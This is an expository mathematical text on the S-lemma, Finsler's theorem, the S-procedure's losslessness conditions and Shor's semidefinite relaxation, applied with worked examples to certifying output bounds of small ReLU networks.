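Most constraints on a network have linear or constant terms, and Dines's theorem fails for such functions. In the earlier certificate for x ≤ 1, for example, the points (1 − x², 1 − x) form a parabola, which is not a convex set. In *On the convexity for the range set of two quadratic functions*, Nguyen, Chu and Sheu (2025) determined exactly when the joint range of two quadratic functions is convex and gave a polynomial-time procedure for checking this.

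Yakubovich's remedy was to add a variable t and multiply each term by a power of t that brings it to degree two. This is called homogenisation, and it amounts to replacing the fixed 1 in the extended vector (1, x) by t. In the example, 1 − x² becomes t² − x² and 1 − x becomes t² − tx. These are quadratic forms, and

t² − tx = ½(t² − x²) + ½(t − x)².

All points of the new joint range therefore lie on or above the line f = ½g. Since t − x and t + x can take any values independently, the range contains every point strictly above the line. The joint range is the open half-plane above the line plus the origin, and f = ½g is the only line that separates it from the forbidden quadrant. The line's slope is the multiplier ½ in the original certificate.

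We still need to check that homogenising preserves the implication. Let F(x, t) and G(x, t) be the new forms, and suppose that G(x, t) ≥ 0. If t is not 0, then F(x, t) = t²f(x/t) and G(x, t) = t²g(x/t), so g(x/t) ≥ 0, which gives f(x/t) ≥ 0 and hence F(x, t) ≥ 0. If t = 0, only the second-degree terms of f and g remain, and those of g are nonnegative at x. Suppose those of f were negative there. We could then start from x₀ and move in the direction x or −x, whichever does not make the linear part of g decrease. Along this path g would stay positive while f fell without limit, which contradicts the implication. G is also positive at (x₀, 1), so the argument for quadratic forms gives a multiplier, and setting t = 1 gives the S-lemma.

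Enlarging the joint range also avoids the extra variable. The enlarged set includes every point that lies above or to the left of a point in the joint range. None of the added points falls in the forbidden quadrant, so it is enough to separate the enlarged set from that quadrant. In the example, the enlargement fills in the parabola and produces a convex region. The enlarged set is convex for any two quadratic functions. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming*, credit this result to Tuy and Tuan and give a complete proof. Nguyen (2025), in *The Joint Range of Quadratic Mapping on Hilbert Space*, extended it to infinite-dimensional spaces.

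### When no point satisfies the constraint strictly

The constraint −x² ≥ 0 allows only x = 0. The claim x ≥ 0 is true there, but a certificate would need a λ ≥ 0 with x + λx² ≥ 0 for every x, and this fails at small negative x whatever λ is. After homogenisation, the joint range consists of the points (−x², tx), which fill the open left half-plane and the origin. Only the vertical axis separates this set from the forbidden quadrant. The multiplier would be the slope of the separating line, and a vertical line has no finite slope.

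In this example the damage is small, because every slightly weaker claim has a certificate:

x + ε = (1/(4ε))(−x²) + (1/(4ε))(x + 2ε)².

The certified bound is therefore still correct, but no multiplier attains it. The multipliers grow as the bound improves, from 25 at ε = 0.01 to 2,500 at ε = 0.0001, and such large values cause numerical problems for a solver.

With two variables the loss can be total. Under the same constraint −x² ≥ 0, the product xy is always 0. But xy + λx² has no lower bound for any λ, because one can fix x = 1 and let y go to minus infinity. The S-procedure then proves no bound at all. Xia, Wang and Sheu (2014), in *S-Lemma with Equality and Its Applications*, describe a weaker statement that survives without strictness, as long as some point satisfies the constraint. For every ε > 0 there is a λ ≥ 0 such that

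f(x) − λg(x) + ε(‖x‖² + 1) ≥ 0 for every x.

Here the added term εy² makes up for the missing square of y.

Engineers face this problem when they design a controller from measurements of an unknown system. *From noisy data to feedback controllers* (van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi, 2020) uses one quadratic matrix inequality to describe all systems compatible with the data, and proves a version of the S-lemma for it. Noise-free data violate the strictness condition, so *A Matrix Finsler's Lemma with Applications to Data-Driven Control* (2021) instead assumes that the matrices have a special structure. Network certificates can also violate strictness, for instance because they contain equations.

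### A second proof, by splitting a matrix

Another proof works with matrices instead of the plane, and it shows more clearly what goes wrong when there are more constraints. Let F and G now be the symmetric matrices of f and g for the extended vector (1, x). If no multiplier exists, the duality theory of semidefinite programs supplies a positive semidefinite matrix Z with

F • Z < 0 and G • Z ≥ 0,

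where the dot means multiplying the matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. If Z happened to be the product of a column (1, x) with its own transpose, these two numbers would be f(x) and g(x), and x would be a counterexample to the implication. In general, Z is only a sum of such products,

Z = p₁p₁ᵀ + … + pᵣpᵣᵀ,

and so behaves like a mixture of several points. The total of the numbers pᵢᵀGpᵢ is nonnegative, but some of them may be negative.

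Sturm and Zhang found a way to repair this, which Pólik and Terlaky set out step by step. Take one vector p with a positive number and another vector q with a negative one, and replace them by

(p + αq)/√(1 + α²) and (q − αp)/√(1 + α²).

This rotation leaves ppᵀ + qqᵀ unchanged for every α. Since one of the two numbers is positive and the other negative, some α makes the first new vector's number 0. After at most r − 1 such steps, none of these numbers is negative. The values pᵢᵀFpᵢ still add up to F • Z, which is negative, so at least one of these values is negative. The corresponding pᵢ satisfies the constraint and violates the claim. Dividing it by its first entry gives (1, x), where x is the counterexample. If that entry is 0, we first add a small multiple of (1, x₀), with the sign chosen so that the constraint still holds.

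For the constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0, let Z be the 2×2 identity matrix. Z can be split using the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the constraint's quadratic form equals 1 and −1, but the second vector doesn't correspond to any x. Rotating both vectors by 45° gives (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, where the form equals 0. These correspond to x = 1 and x = −1, the two ends of the allowed interval.

A rotation of two vectors has only one free angle. Once it has dealt with one constraint, nothing is left to adjust for another. A theorem by Gábor Pataki expresses this as a count. If a positive semidefinite matrix must satisfy k linear equations, and such a matrix exists, then there is one whose rank r obeys

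r(r + 1)/2 ≤ k.

One claim and one constraint fix two numbers, F • Z and G • Z, so k = 2. Z can then be chosen with rank at most 1, which means a single vector gives the same two values. A second constraint makes k = 3, which also allows rank 2. A rank-2 matrix can be a mixture of two points that satisfies both constraints on average, although neither point satisfies both.

### Finsler's theorem and equations

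Finsler's theorem applies to an equality constraint. Let A and B be symmetric matrices, and suppose that xᵀAx > 0 for every nonzero x with xᵀBx = 0. Then A + μB is positive definite for some number μ, meaning that xᵀ(A + μB)x > 0 for every nonzero x. The multiplier μ may have either sign because the constraint is an equality. *Existence of Continuous or Constant Finsler's Variables for Parameter-Dependent Systems* (2017) describes the theorem as equivalent to the S-lemma.

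The theorem needs no strictness condition on the constraint because its assumption, xᵀAx > 0, is strict. If the assumption is only xᵀAx ≥ 0, a multiplier still exists when xᵀBx takes both positive and negative values (Caverly and Forbes), but may not exist otherwise. The form xy is again an example, this time with the equation x² = 0.

Equations with linear terms behave almost as well. Xia and colleagues proved that if h takes both signs and f ≥ 0 wherever h = 0, a multiplier can fail to exist only when h is linear (possibly with a constant) and the quadratic part of f has exactly one negative eigenvalue. This exception can arise in networks when a neuron is off for all allowed inputs, so that its output satisfies y = 0. The inequality x² − y² ≥ 0 is then true, but no μ makes x² − y² + μy nonnegative everywhere. Substituting y = 0 leaves x² ≥ 0, which needs no multiplier. For quadratic claims,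 substituting a linear equation is therefore safer than adding it with a multiplier.

### Minimising a quadratic function over a ball

Many optimisation algorithms approximate a complicated function near the current point with a quadratic, then minimise the quadratic over a ball small enough for the approximation to be accurate. The ball is called the trust region, and the minimisation is called the trust-region problem. The quadratic need not be convex, so the problem can have local minima that are not global.

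For example, let

q(x, y) = 20x² − 5y² − 168x − 24y

on the disc x² + y² ≤ 25. The term −5y² makes q nonconvex. It has a local minimum of −325 at (4, −3), where a method that only moves downhill could get stuck, but its value at (3, 4) is −500.

To prove that q ≥ m on the disc, one needs a λ ≥ 0 for which q − m − λ(25 − x² − y²) is nonnegative everywhere. The coefficient of y² in this remainder is λ − 5, and the term −24y forces it to be positive, so λ > 5. Completing the squares gives the best m for each λ:

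m = −25λ − 84²/(20 + λ) − 12²/(λ − 5).

| Multiplier λ | Lower bound m |
|---|---|
| 6 | −565.4 |
| 7 | −508.3 |
| 8 | −500 |
| 9 | −504.3 |
| 10 | −514 |

Every row is a valid bound, and λ = 8 gives the best one. The certificate is

q + 500 = 8(25 − x² − y²) + 28(x − 3)² + 3(y − 4)².

Both squares are zero at (3, 4), so −500 is the true minimum. The S-lemma guarantees that for every quadratic function on every ball of positive radius, some λ gives a lower bound equal to the true minimum. In n dimensions, finding m and λ means solving a semidefinite program with two unknowns and a matrix of n + 1 rows.

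### What the lemma covers in a network

An ellipsoid is a single quadratic constraint, so the S-lemma applies to any network, or part of one, that is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) on an ellipsoid of inputs. Substituting the map into a linear or quadratic claim about the output gives a quadratic function of the input x, and the certified bound is exact. For a linear output wᵀx + b on the ball with centre c and radius r, the largest value is wᵀc + b + r‖w‖. A quadratic claim, for example, might limit the distance between the output and some target point. Finding the largest such distance is a nonconvex trust-region problem, because it maximises a convex function. The lemma doesn't cover a box in two or more dimensions, which needs several constraints.

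A ReLU network is affine on any region where no neuron switches between active and inactive. We can test this one layer at a time with the formula for linear outputs. A first-layer neuron with pre-activation wᵀx + b keeps its state on the whole ball exactly when |wᵀc + b| ≥ r‖w‖. If every neuron in that layer meets this condition, the next layer's pre-activations are also affine functions of x on the ball, and the same test applies to them.

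Take Bollig's network on the disc with centre (2, 1) and radius ½. There x₂ is at least 0.5 and x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 − √2/2, or about 0.29. The first two neurons are therefore always on and the third is always off, so the output is x₁. Its maximum is 2.5, and the multiplier 1 proves it:

2.5 − x₁ = (¼ − (x₁ − 2)² − (x₂ − 1)²) + (x₁ − 2.5)² + (x₂ − 1)².

If some inputs in the ellipsoid switch a neuron on and others switch it off, the output is no longer a quadratic function of x alone. The neuron's output y must then be a separate variable with its own constraints, and the S-lemma no longer applies, as in the one-neuron example of the previous section.

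## Cases in which several constraints lose nothing

As the first section showed, the constraints u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 imply uv ≥ 1, but no multipliers prove it. To see why, take the points (t, −t) and (−t, t) for any t ≥ 1. Each point violates one of the linear constraints, but the averages over the two points satisfy all four, because u and v average 0 while u² and v² average t². The average of uv is −t². If some multipliers proved uv ≥ m, the remainder would be nonnegative at both points, so its average would be too. But this average is at most −t² − m, which is negative for large t. The S-procedure therefore proves no lower bound on uv, although the true minimum is 1.

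The same reasoning applies to any list of constraints. With m constraints gᵢ(v) ≥ 0 and the claim f(v) ≥ 0, the joint range is a set in m + 1 dimensions. The claim is true exactly when no point of this set lies in the forbidden region, where every gᵢ is nonnegative and f is negative. De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty prove that if some point satisfies all the constraints strictly, multipliers exist exactly when no average of points in the joint range lies in this region either.

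If the joint range is convex, averaging adds no new points and the S-procedure is lossless. With three or more functions, however, the joint range is usually not convex. Pólik and Terlaky report that deciding whether a list of quadratic functions has a convex joint range is NP-hard, so there is no quick general test. The known lossless cases all rely on special structure that makes up for the missing convexity.

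### Linear and convex constraints

By Farkas's lemma, if the claim and all the constraints are linear, multipliers exist for any number of constraints, as long as some point satisfies them all. The more general Farkas theorem from the previous section allows a convex f and concave gᵢ if some point satisfies the constraints strictly. In this case, at the average of several points, f is at most the average of its values at those points, and each gᵢ is at least the average of its values. If these averages lay in the forbidden region, the average point would therefore be a counterexample to the claim.

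Most of the constraints for a ReLU network fit this theorem. The constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z are linear, 1 − x² is concave, and the claim d − y ≥ 0 is linear. Only the equation y(z − y) = 0 doesn't fit, because the product y(z − y) is neither convex nor concave. It curves upwards along the line y = z/2, where it equals z²/4, and downwards along the line z = 0, where it equals −y². Without this equation, y has no upper bound.

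One can replace the equation by a linear limit. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the ReLU's curve stays below the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), so y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). For Bollig's network on the box from −1 to 1, this gives y₁ ≤ 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 and y₂ ≤ (1 + x₂)/2, and

2 − (y₁ + y₂ − y₃) = (1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 − y₁) + ((1 + x₂)/2 − y₂) + y₃ + ½(1 − x₁).

The certified bound is 2. No method could get a better bound from these linear constraints, because x = (1, 0) and y = (3/2, 1/2, 0) satisfy them all and give 2. The S-procedure therefore loses nothing here. The network's true maximum is 1, and the entire gap comes from describing the neurons with linear constraints.

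### Two constraints without linear terms

Boris Polyak proved in 1998 that two constraints can be lossless in at least three real variables. Foucart and Liao (2021), in *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in Hilbert Spaces*, state his theorem with these hypotheses:

- The claim and both constraints have no linear terms, though they may have constants.
- Some point satisfies both constraints strictly.
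- Some combination of the two constraints' quadratic parts, with weights of either sign, is positive definite.

If there are no constants either, the definite combination may also include the claim.

For example, let p and q be vectors in the plane of length at most 1. Their sum has length at most 2, and the certificate is

4 − ‖p + q‖² = 2(1 − ‖p‖²) + 2(1 − ‖q‖²) + ‖p − q‖².

Pólik and Terlaky use the theorem to decide whether one ellipsoid contains every sum of one point from each of two others, which is useful for bounding the combined error of two measurements.

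The definite combination matters because, in suitable coordinates, it is the squared length of the vector. For three quadratic forms, it is then enough to show that the other two have a convex joint range on the unit sphere. Brickman proved this in 1961 for three or more variables. It fails in two variables, where the sphere is a circle and the forms x² − y² and 2xy trace out only the circumference of a circle, which is not convex. On a sphere in three dimensions, one can usually keep one form fixed while moving along a curve on which the other changes continuously.

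The theorem does fail in two variables. Pólik and Terlaky give a counterexample, and the following one works the same way with simpler numbers. The constraints

2x² − 3xy − 2y² ≥ 0 and 9x² − 4y² ≥ 0

imply 3x² − 4xy − 4y² ≥ 0. To see this, let s = y/x. The constraints say that −2 ≤ s ≤ ½ and −3/2 ≤ s ≤ 3/2, and the claim says that −3/2 ≤ s ≤ ½, which is exactly the overlap. But adding up the values at (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives 0 and 5 for the constraints and −1 for the claim, so no multipliers exist. The point (1, 0) satisfies both constraints strictly. A definite combination exists as well, since the weights 52/32 and 5/32 for the constraints and −39/32 for the claim give x² + y². Only the third variable is missing.

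As the previous section explained, the joint range of two quadratic functions becomes convex when one adds all points with a larger f or a smaller g. De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty conjectured that this can fail for three functions, but had no counterexample. The example above is one, because they also prove that convexity of the enlarged set, together with a strict point, would guarantee multipliers.

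ReLU constraints fail Polyak's first hypothesis, since y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the claim d − y ≥ 0 all have linear terms. Homogenising removes these terms but not the excess of constraints. The theorem can cover a single neuron with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 if one keeps only the inequality xy − y² ≥ 0. With the extra variable t, the constraints become t² − x² ≥ 0 and xy − y² ≥ 0, and the claim becomes dt² − ty ≥ 0. For every d > 1 there is a definite combination:

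2d(dt² − ty) − (t² − x²) − 2(xy − y²) = (x − y)² + (y − dt)² + (d² − 1)t².

The theorem therefore implies the exact bound found earlier for this neuron. On the interval −4 ≤ x ≤ 1, the claim y ≤ 1.02 is also true, but it has no certificate because the certified bound is 25/24. The theorem's other hypotheses still hold there, so the one requiring a definite combination must fail. A second neuron with the same input adds a third constraint, which is more than the theorem allows.

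Linear terms cause losses even in very small problems. The constraints 1 − x² ≥ 0 and x ≥ 0 imply x − x² ≥ 0, but no nonnegative constant multipliers can prove it, because the values at x = 1 and x = −1 average to 0 for both constraints and to −1 for x − x². For one linear inequality and one quadratic constraint whose region is convex, Pólik and Terlaky describe a remedy that lets the multiplier of the linear inequality be a linear function instead of a number. In this example, the certificate is x − x² = (1 − x) · x, and the multiplier 1 − x is nonnegative wherever 1 − x² ≥ 0. They note that finding such a multiplier is, in general, no easier than solving the original problem.

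With more constraints, a weaker guarantee holds. Suppose that m quadratic forms in N variables, with m ≤ N, are all positive at some point, and that another form is nonnegative wherever all m are. Then, for some choice of multipliers, subtracting the weighted sum of the m forms from the other form leaves a matrix with at most m − 1 negative eigenvalues. With m = 1, this is the S-lemma for forms. But even with only one constraint per input and neuron, a network with 784 inputs and 500 neurons has 1,284 constraints. Its matrix has 1,285 rows, so the theorem guarantees only two nonnegative eigenvalues.

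### Complex numbers and quaternions

The S-procedure is lossless for more constraints if the variables are complex. The forms are then Hermitian, meaning they take only real values. *Conic S-Procedure and Constrained Dissipativity* (Fradkov) notes that the S-procedure is lossless for two such constraints, but in general not for three. *Quaternion matrix decomposition and its theoretical implications* (He, Jiang and Zhu, 2021) extended this to four constraints over the quaternions, numbers with one real and three imaginary parts.

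The numbers one, two and four come from the rotation argument in the previous section, which mixes two vectors p and q into p + αq and a matching second vector. The aim is to give every vector an equal share of each constraint's total. Suppose that p and q already have equal shares for some constraints. To keep those shares equal, the cross term between p and q must vanish, so α must satisfy one linear equation per constraint. The size of α is still free, and solving a quadratic equation for it settles one more constraint. A real α has one coordinate and can settle only one constraint, a complex α has two and can settle two, and a quaternion has four, so it can satisfy three linear equations and still leave its size free for a fourth constraint.

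Treating a network's real inputs as complex doesn't help. For a real symmetric matrix A, the complex vector p + iq gives the value pᵀAp + qᵀAq, so it acts like two real points whose values are added. In the two-variable example above, (1, 0) and (0, 1) combine into the complex vector (1, i), which satisfies both constraints and violates the claim. The S-procedure is lossless over the complex numbers because the claim is false there, but a network's bound only has to hold for one real vector of activations at a time.

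### Diagonal constraints and sign patterns

If all the functions are weighted sums of squares, possibly with constants, the S-procedure is lossless for any number of constraints. Substituting sⱼ = xⱼ² makes the functions linear, so Farkas's lemma applies. Pólik and Terlaky also treat the case where the constraints and the claim are all linear combinations of the same two quadratic forms. The joint range is convex because it is a linear image of a convex set in the plane, so multipliers exist if some point satisfies every constraint strictly.

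A neuron's constraint contains the product of z and y, but a change of variables can remove it. With w = y − z/2,

zy − y² = ¼z² − w².

The claim d − y becomes d − w − ½z, which still has linear terms. *Conditional Infimum, Hidden Convexity and S-Procedure* (Chancelier and De Lara, 2026) covers claims with such terms. Its constraints are weighted sums of squares with constants, while the claim may also have linear terms and products of two variables. The S-procedure loses nothing if one can reverse the signs of some variables so that none of these extra terms has a positive coefficient.

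For fixed squares sⱼ, the claim's function is then smallest when each variable equals the corresponding √sⱼ. At that point the extra terms are negative multiples of √sⱼ and √(sⱼsₖ), so the smallest value is a convex function of the squares. The constraints are linear in the squares, so by Farkas's theorem the multipliers exist whenever some point satisfies every constraint strictly. Checking the signs takes time proportional to the number of variables and product terms.

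The sign condition can't be dropped. Pólik and Terlaky give an example with the claim

x² + y² + z² + 2.2(xy + yz + zx) ≥ 0

and the constraint 2.1x² − y² − z² ≥ 0, together with the two similar constraints in which y or z takes the place of x. The claim is true, but no multipliers exist. Over the vectors (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), each constraint adds up to 0.2 and the claim to −0.6. Reversing signs can't make all three products negative, because two of the three variables always end up with the same sign. Chancelier and De Lara also state a losslessness result for diagonal constraints without the sign condition, but this example satisfies its hypotheses and contradicts it.

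The argument extends to constraints with linear terms and products if the same sign reversals make the coefficients of all these terms nonnegative. Each constraint function is then largest at the point where the claim's function is smallest, and it is concave in the squares there.

In a ReLU network, the equation y(z − y) = 0 fails this test because it stands for two inequalities with opposite signs. The constraint y − z ≥ 0 also conflicts with yz − y² ≥ 0, since z has a negative coefficient in the first and a positive coefficient in the second. But if one keeps only yz − y² ≥ 0 for each neuron, some networks pass. Their weights and biases are all nonnegative, and their input intervals satisfy l + u ≥ 0, which matters because (x − l)(u − x) contains the linear term (l + u)x. This explains the difference between the two intervals for the single neuron, since l + u is 0 for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 but −3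 for −4 ≤ x ≤ 1. Certificates are of little use for such networks, however, because their output never falls when an input rises, so setting every input to its upper limit gives the maximum.

Bollig's network fails the test. Its first neuron contributes the term −x₂y₁, and its second contributes x₂y₂. The claim contains −y₁ and −y₂, so neither y₁ nor y₂ can change sign. The first neuron's term then requires x₂ to change sign, but the second's requires x₂ to keep its sign.

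### Lossless sets of matrices

In 2000, Iwasaki, Meinsma and Fu based a definition of losslessness on the splitting argument. *Optimal Guaranteed Cost Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems subject to Structured Uncertainties* (Massera, Terra and Wolf, 2018) restates it. The definition applies to a family of symmetric matrices that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. Each matrix G in the family gives a constraint vᵀGv ≥ 0, so there may be infinitely many constraints. The family is lossless if every nonzero positive semidefinite matrix Z with G • Z ≥ 0 for all G in the family is a sum of products ppᵀ in which each vector p satisfies all the constraints.

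For a lossless family, vᵀFv is positive at every nonzero v that satisfies the constraints if and only if F − G is positive definite for some G in the family. If there is no such G, duality gives a nonzero Z with F • Z ≤ 0 and G • Z ≥ 0 for all G in the family. Splitting Z then produces a nonzero v that satisfies the constraints but has vᵀFv ≤ 0. The positive multiples of a single matrix form a lossless family, by the rotation argument.

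Even a single neuron's constraints can fail to form a lossless family under this definition. For the interval −4 ≤ x ≤ 1, let p = (1, 3/2, 3/2) and q = (1, −3/2, 0), where the entries stand for 1, x and y, and let Z = 25ppᵀ + 11qqᵀ. Both points lie on the ReLU's curve, so they satisfy the ReLU constraints. The interval constraint (x + 4)(1 − x) ≥ 0 has the value −11/4 at p and 25/4 at q, which cancel under the weights 25 and 11. Z therefore satisfies every constraint in total. Its average output is 25 × (3/2)/36, or 25/24. If Z split into vectors that each satisfied the constraints, its average output could be at most 1, so no such split exists.

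### Signals over infinite time

Control engineers can often use a much stronger theorem. According to Fradkov, Alexandre Megretski and Sergei Treil proved in 1990 that the S-procedure is lossless for any number of constraints if all the functions are integrals, from time 0 to infinity, of quadratic forms in signals. The signals must have finite energy, meaning that the integral of their square is finite. A typical constraint limits the total energy leaving some component to at most the total energy entering it. As before, a strict point ensures that the multipliers give a certificate.

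The convexity comes from being able to delay signals. Suppose two signals give two points of the joint range, and we want the average of those points. We multiply both signals by √½, play one, wait until it has almost died out, and then play the other. The two signals hardly overlap, so the cross terms in the integrals are close to 0 and the values add up to almost the desired average. Waiting longer makes the error arbitrarily small. Fradkov describes Yakubovich's general version, in which any sequence of operations can replace the delays if it preserves the values of the integrals and makes the cross terms vanish in the same way.

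The theorem does not make the S-procedure any stronger. Suppose x and y in the two-variable example change over time, and the two constraints have to hold only for the integrals. A signal that equals (1, 0) for one second, (0, 1) for the next and zero afterwards gives the same totals as before. The claim holds at any moment when both constraints hold, but it fails for the integrals. The matrix inequality is the same in both settings and has no solution in either, which is the right answer for signals because the claim is false for them.

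A feedforward network has no time axis, so its signals can't be shifted in time. It processes one input, and each neuron has to satisfy its constraints for that input, so a violation can't be offset later. A certificate for the network, however, would also have to cover sequences of inputs and activations that satisfy the constraints only on average. For the neuron with −4 ≤ x ≤ 1, one such sequence alternates between x = 3/2 and x = −3/2 in the ratio 25 to 11, so no certificate can prove a bound below 25/24.

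When a ReLU network controls a machine over time, an engineer may describe the network only by integral constraints. By the theorem, the S-procedure is then lossless for the set of all components that satisfy those constraints. The actual network satisfies its constraints at every moment, which is a stronger condition, so the machine may be safe with this network even if no certificate exists.

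## Where the loss comes from

The certified bound for a single neuron on the interval −4 ≤ x ≤ 1 is too high because a mixture of two inputs satisfies the constraints on average. All of the S-procedure's loss on a ReLU network comes from mixtures like this one. A second semidefinite program, called Shor's relaxation, finds the worst mixture.

### From points to matrices

One neuron has the extended vector v = (1, x, y). Multiplying it, as a column, by its own transpose gives a matrix Z = vvᵀ of all the pairwise products:

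| | 1 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | y |
| x | x | x² | xy |
| y | y | xy | y² |

Every quadratic function of x and y is a linear function of these entries. For example, xy − y² is one entry minus another. In general, a constraint with matrix G has the value G • Z, where the dot again means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

Maximising the output therefore means maximising a linear function of Z under linear constraints, where Z has a 1 in the top left corner and Z = vvᵀ for some v. A matrix with that corner entry can be written as vvᵀ exactly when it is positive semidefinite and has rank one. Only the rank condition makes the problem hard, because the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two, so the allowed matrices don't form a convex set. Shor's relaxation drops the rank condition and keeps the other constraints.

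Without that condition, the entries of Z need not be products of single numbers, so we write them as ⟨x⟩, ⟨x²⟩, ⟨xy⟩ and so on. *Relaxations and Randomized methods for nonconvex QCQPs* (d'Aspremont and Boyd, 2003) interprets them as averages over a random point. If Z is positive semidefinite, the numbers ⟨x²⟩ − ⟨x⟩², ⟨xy⟩ − ⟨x⟩⟨y⟩ and ⟨y²⟩ − ⟨y⟩² are the entries of a covariance matrix, so some random point (x, y) has exactly these averages. The random point satisfies every constraint on average, though individual draws may violate them. Shor's relaxation maximises the average output over all such random points.

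### Two programs with one answer

Every matrix Z that Shor's relaxation allows puts a floor under what the S-procedure can prove. Take any certificate for the bound d, with multipliers λᵢ and remainder matrix R. Then

d − C • Z = λ₁(G₁ • Z) + … + λₘ(Gₘ • Z) + R • Z.

The terms with multipliers are nonnegative because Z satisfies the constraints. The last term is also nonnegative, because Z is a sum of products ppᵀ and each contributes pᵀRp ≥ 0. So d is at least C • Z, the average output under Z.

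The S-procedure itself appears when one takes the dual of Shor's relaxation. Give the constraints the multipliers λᵢ and the condition on the corner entry the multiplier d, and add the weighted constraints to the objective. The result is

C • Z + λ₁(G₁ • Z) + … + λₘ(Gₘ • Z) + d(1 − E • Z) = d − R • Z.

Now let Z be any positive semidefinite matrix. If R is positive semidefinite, the largest value is d, at Z = 0. If R is not, some vector p has pᵀRp < 0, and taking Z to be a large multiple of ppᵀ makes the value arbitrarily large. The search for the best certificate is the dual problem, which makes this largest value as small as possible by minimising d subject to R being positive semidefinite.

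Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Semidefinite Programming Relaxations of Non-Convex Problems in Control and Combinatorial Optimization*, observed that Shor's bound and the S-procedure follow easily from each other, and that this connection did not seem to be well known. d'Aspremont and Boyd take the dual of the original quadratic problem to get the S-procedure, then take the dual of that to get Shor's relaxation. They warn that some formulations of the same problem give better bounds than others.

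Azuma and colleagues set out the same relationship for DeepSDP. For one neuron with l ≤ x ≤ u, each unknown in DeepSDP belongs to one condition on the matrix:

| Unknown in DeepSDP | Condition in Shor's relaxation |
|---|---|
| γ ≥ 0 | (l + u)⟨x⟩ − lu − ⟨x²⟩ ≥ 0 |
| η ≥ 0 | ⟨y⟩ ≥ 0 |
| ν ≥ 0 | ⟨y⟩ ≥ ⟨x⟩ |
| λ, of either sign | ⟨xy⟩ = ⟨y²⟩ |
| d | the corner entry is 1 |

The right-hand column is the program of Raghunathan and colleagues. A coupling constraint adds a multiplier to the left-hand column and a linear inequality to the right-hand column.

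When there is a single quadratic constraint and a strictly feasible point, the S-lemma guarantees that the original optimum, the best certified bound and the value of Shor's relaxation are equal. *Revisiting Strong Duality, Hidden Convexity, and Gradient Dominance* (2025) works through this case and proves a similar result for the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in controller design.

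### One neuron on a lopsided interval

Let y = max(0, x) with −9 ≤ x ≤ 1. The true maximum is 1, but the best certificate proves only y ≤ 25/16:

25/16 − y = (1/16)(1 − x)(x + 9) + ¼(xy − y²) + ¼(y − 2 − x/2)².

Expanding the terms confirms the identity. The first term is 9/16 − x/2 − x²/16, and the square is 1 + x/2 + x²/16 + y²/4 − xy/4 − y. In their sum, the x and x² terms cancel. The middle term then cancels y²/4 − xy/4, which leaves 25/16 − y.

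No choice of multipliers does better, because of this matrix:

| | 1 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −7/8 | 25/16 |
| x | −7/8 | 16 | 25/4 |
| y | 25/16 | 25/4 | 25/4 |

The matrix satisfies every condition of the relaxation. The interval constraint equals 9 + 7 − 16 = 0, ⟨xy⟩ equals ⟨y²⟩, and ⟨y⟩ is above both 0 and ⟨x⟩. The matrix is positive semidefinite because its entries are the moments of a mixture of two points, (x, y) = (4, 4) with probability 25/64 and (−4, 0) with probability 39/64. The average output ⟨y⟩ is 25/16, so every certified bound is at least 25/16.

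The loss comes from the input 4, which lies outside the interval, and not from the activation constraints, since both points lie on the ReLU's curve. The function (1 − x)(x + 9) is −39 at x = 4 and 25 at x = −4, and these values cancel when weighted by the given probabilities. The function is nonnegative exactly on the interval, as it should be, but it is large in the middle, and in a weighted sum those large values can offset negative values from outside the interval.

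The three ReLU constraints and the interval constraint describe the neuron exactly, so the whole gap of 9/16 comes from the S-procedure. A much cruder method avoids it. The chord from (−9, 0) to (1, 1) gives y ≤ (x + 9)/10, which is at most 1. Raghunathan and colleagues also noted that for a ReLU in isolation, the linear relaxation is tighter than the semidefinite one. (The product constraint y(1 − x) ≥ 0 would repair this neuron, since its average under the matrix is 25/16 − 25/4, which is negative.)

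The worst mixture also helps choose inputs to test. d'Aspremont and Boyd draw random points with the mean and covariance given by Z, round each to an allowed point and keep the best. On a least-squares problem with 100 unknowns, each either 1 or −1, the best of 1,000 samples came within 2.6% of the semidefinite bound, so the bound is off by at most that much. For the neuron, rounding the input 4 to the nearest allowed value gives x = 1, whose output is 1. Without knowing the true maximum, one could conclude that it lies between 1 and 25/16.

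### Vectors that fail to line up

Raghunathan and colleagues also described the relaxation geometrically, and Zhang (2020) developed this description further in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*. The entries of any positive semidefinite matrix are the dot products of some list of vectors. For one neuron, call these vectors e, X and Y, so that ⟨x⟩ = e·X, ⟨x²⟩ = ‖X‖², ⟨xy⟩ = X·Y and so on. The corner entry is 1, so e is a unit vector. If e points upwards, ⟨x⟩ and ⟨y⟩ are the heights of X and Y.

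Each number in the network is now a vector. If Z has rank one, all the vectors lie on one line, and their heights are ordinary numbers that satisfy the original constraints. Zhang calls the relaxation tight only if a rank-one Z is its unique solution, because otherwise a standard solver tends to return a solution of higher rank.

The condition ⟨xy⟩ = ⟨y²⟩ says that Y·(Y − X) = 0, so Y is perpendicular to Y − X. By Thales's theorem, Y then lies on the sphere that has the segment from the origin to X as a diameter. The conditions ⟨y⟩ ≥ 0 and ⟨y⟩ ≥ ⟨x⟩ cut off everything below a certain height. If one keeps only the inequality ⟨xy⟩ ≥ ⟨y²⟩, as Zhang does, Y may also lie inside the sphere, and the allowed region is a solid spherical cap. In both versions, the centre of the sphere is X/2 and its radius is ‖X‖/2, so the greatest possible height of Y is

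½(⟨x⟩ + ‖X‖).

If X lies on the line through e, then ‖X‖ = |⟨x⟩| and the formula gives max(0, ⟨x⟩), which is the ReLU. Otherwise, ‖X‖ is larger than |⟨x⟩|, and the greatest height exceeds the ReLU's value by (‖X‖ − |⟨x⟩|)/2.

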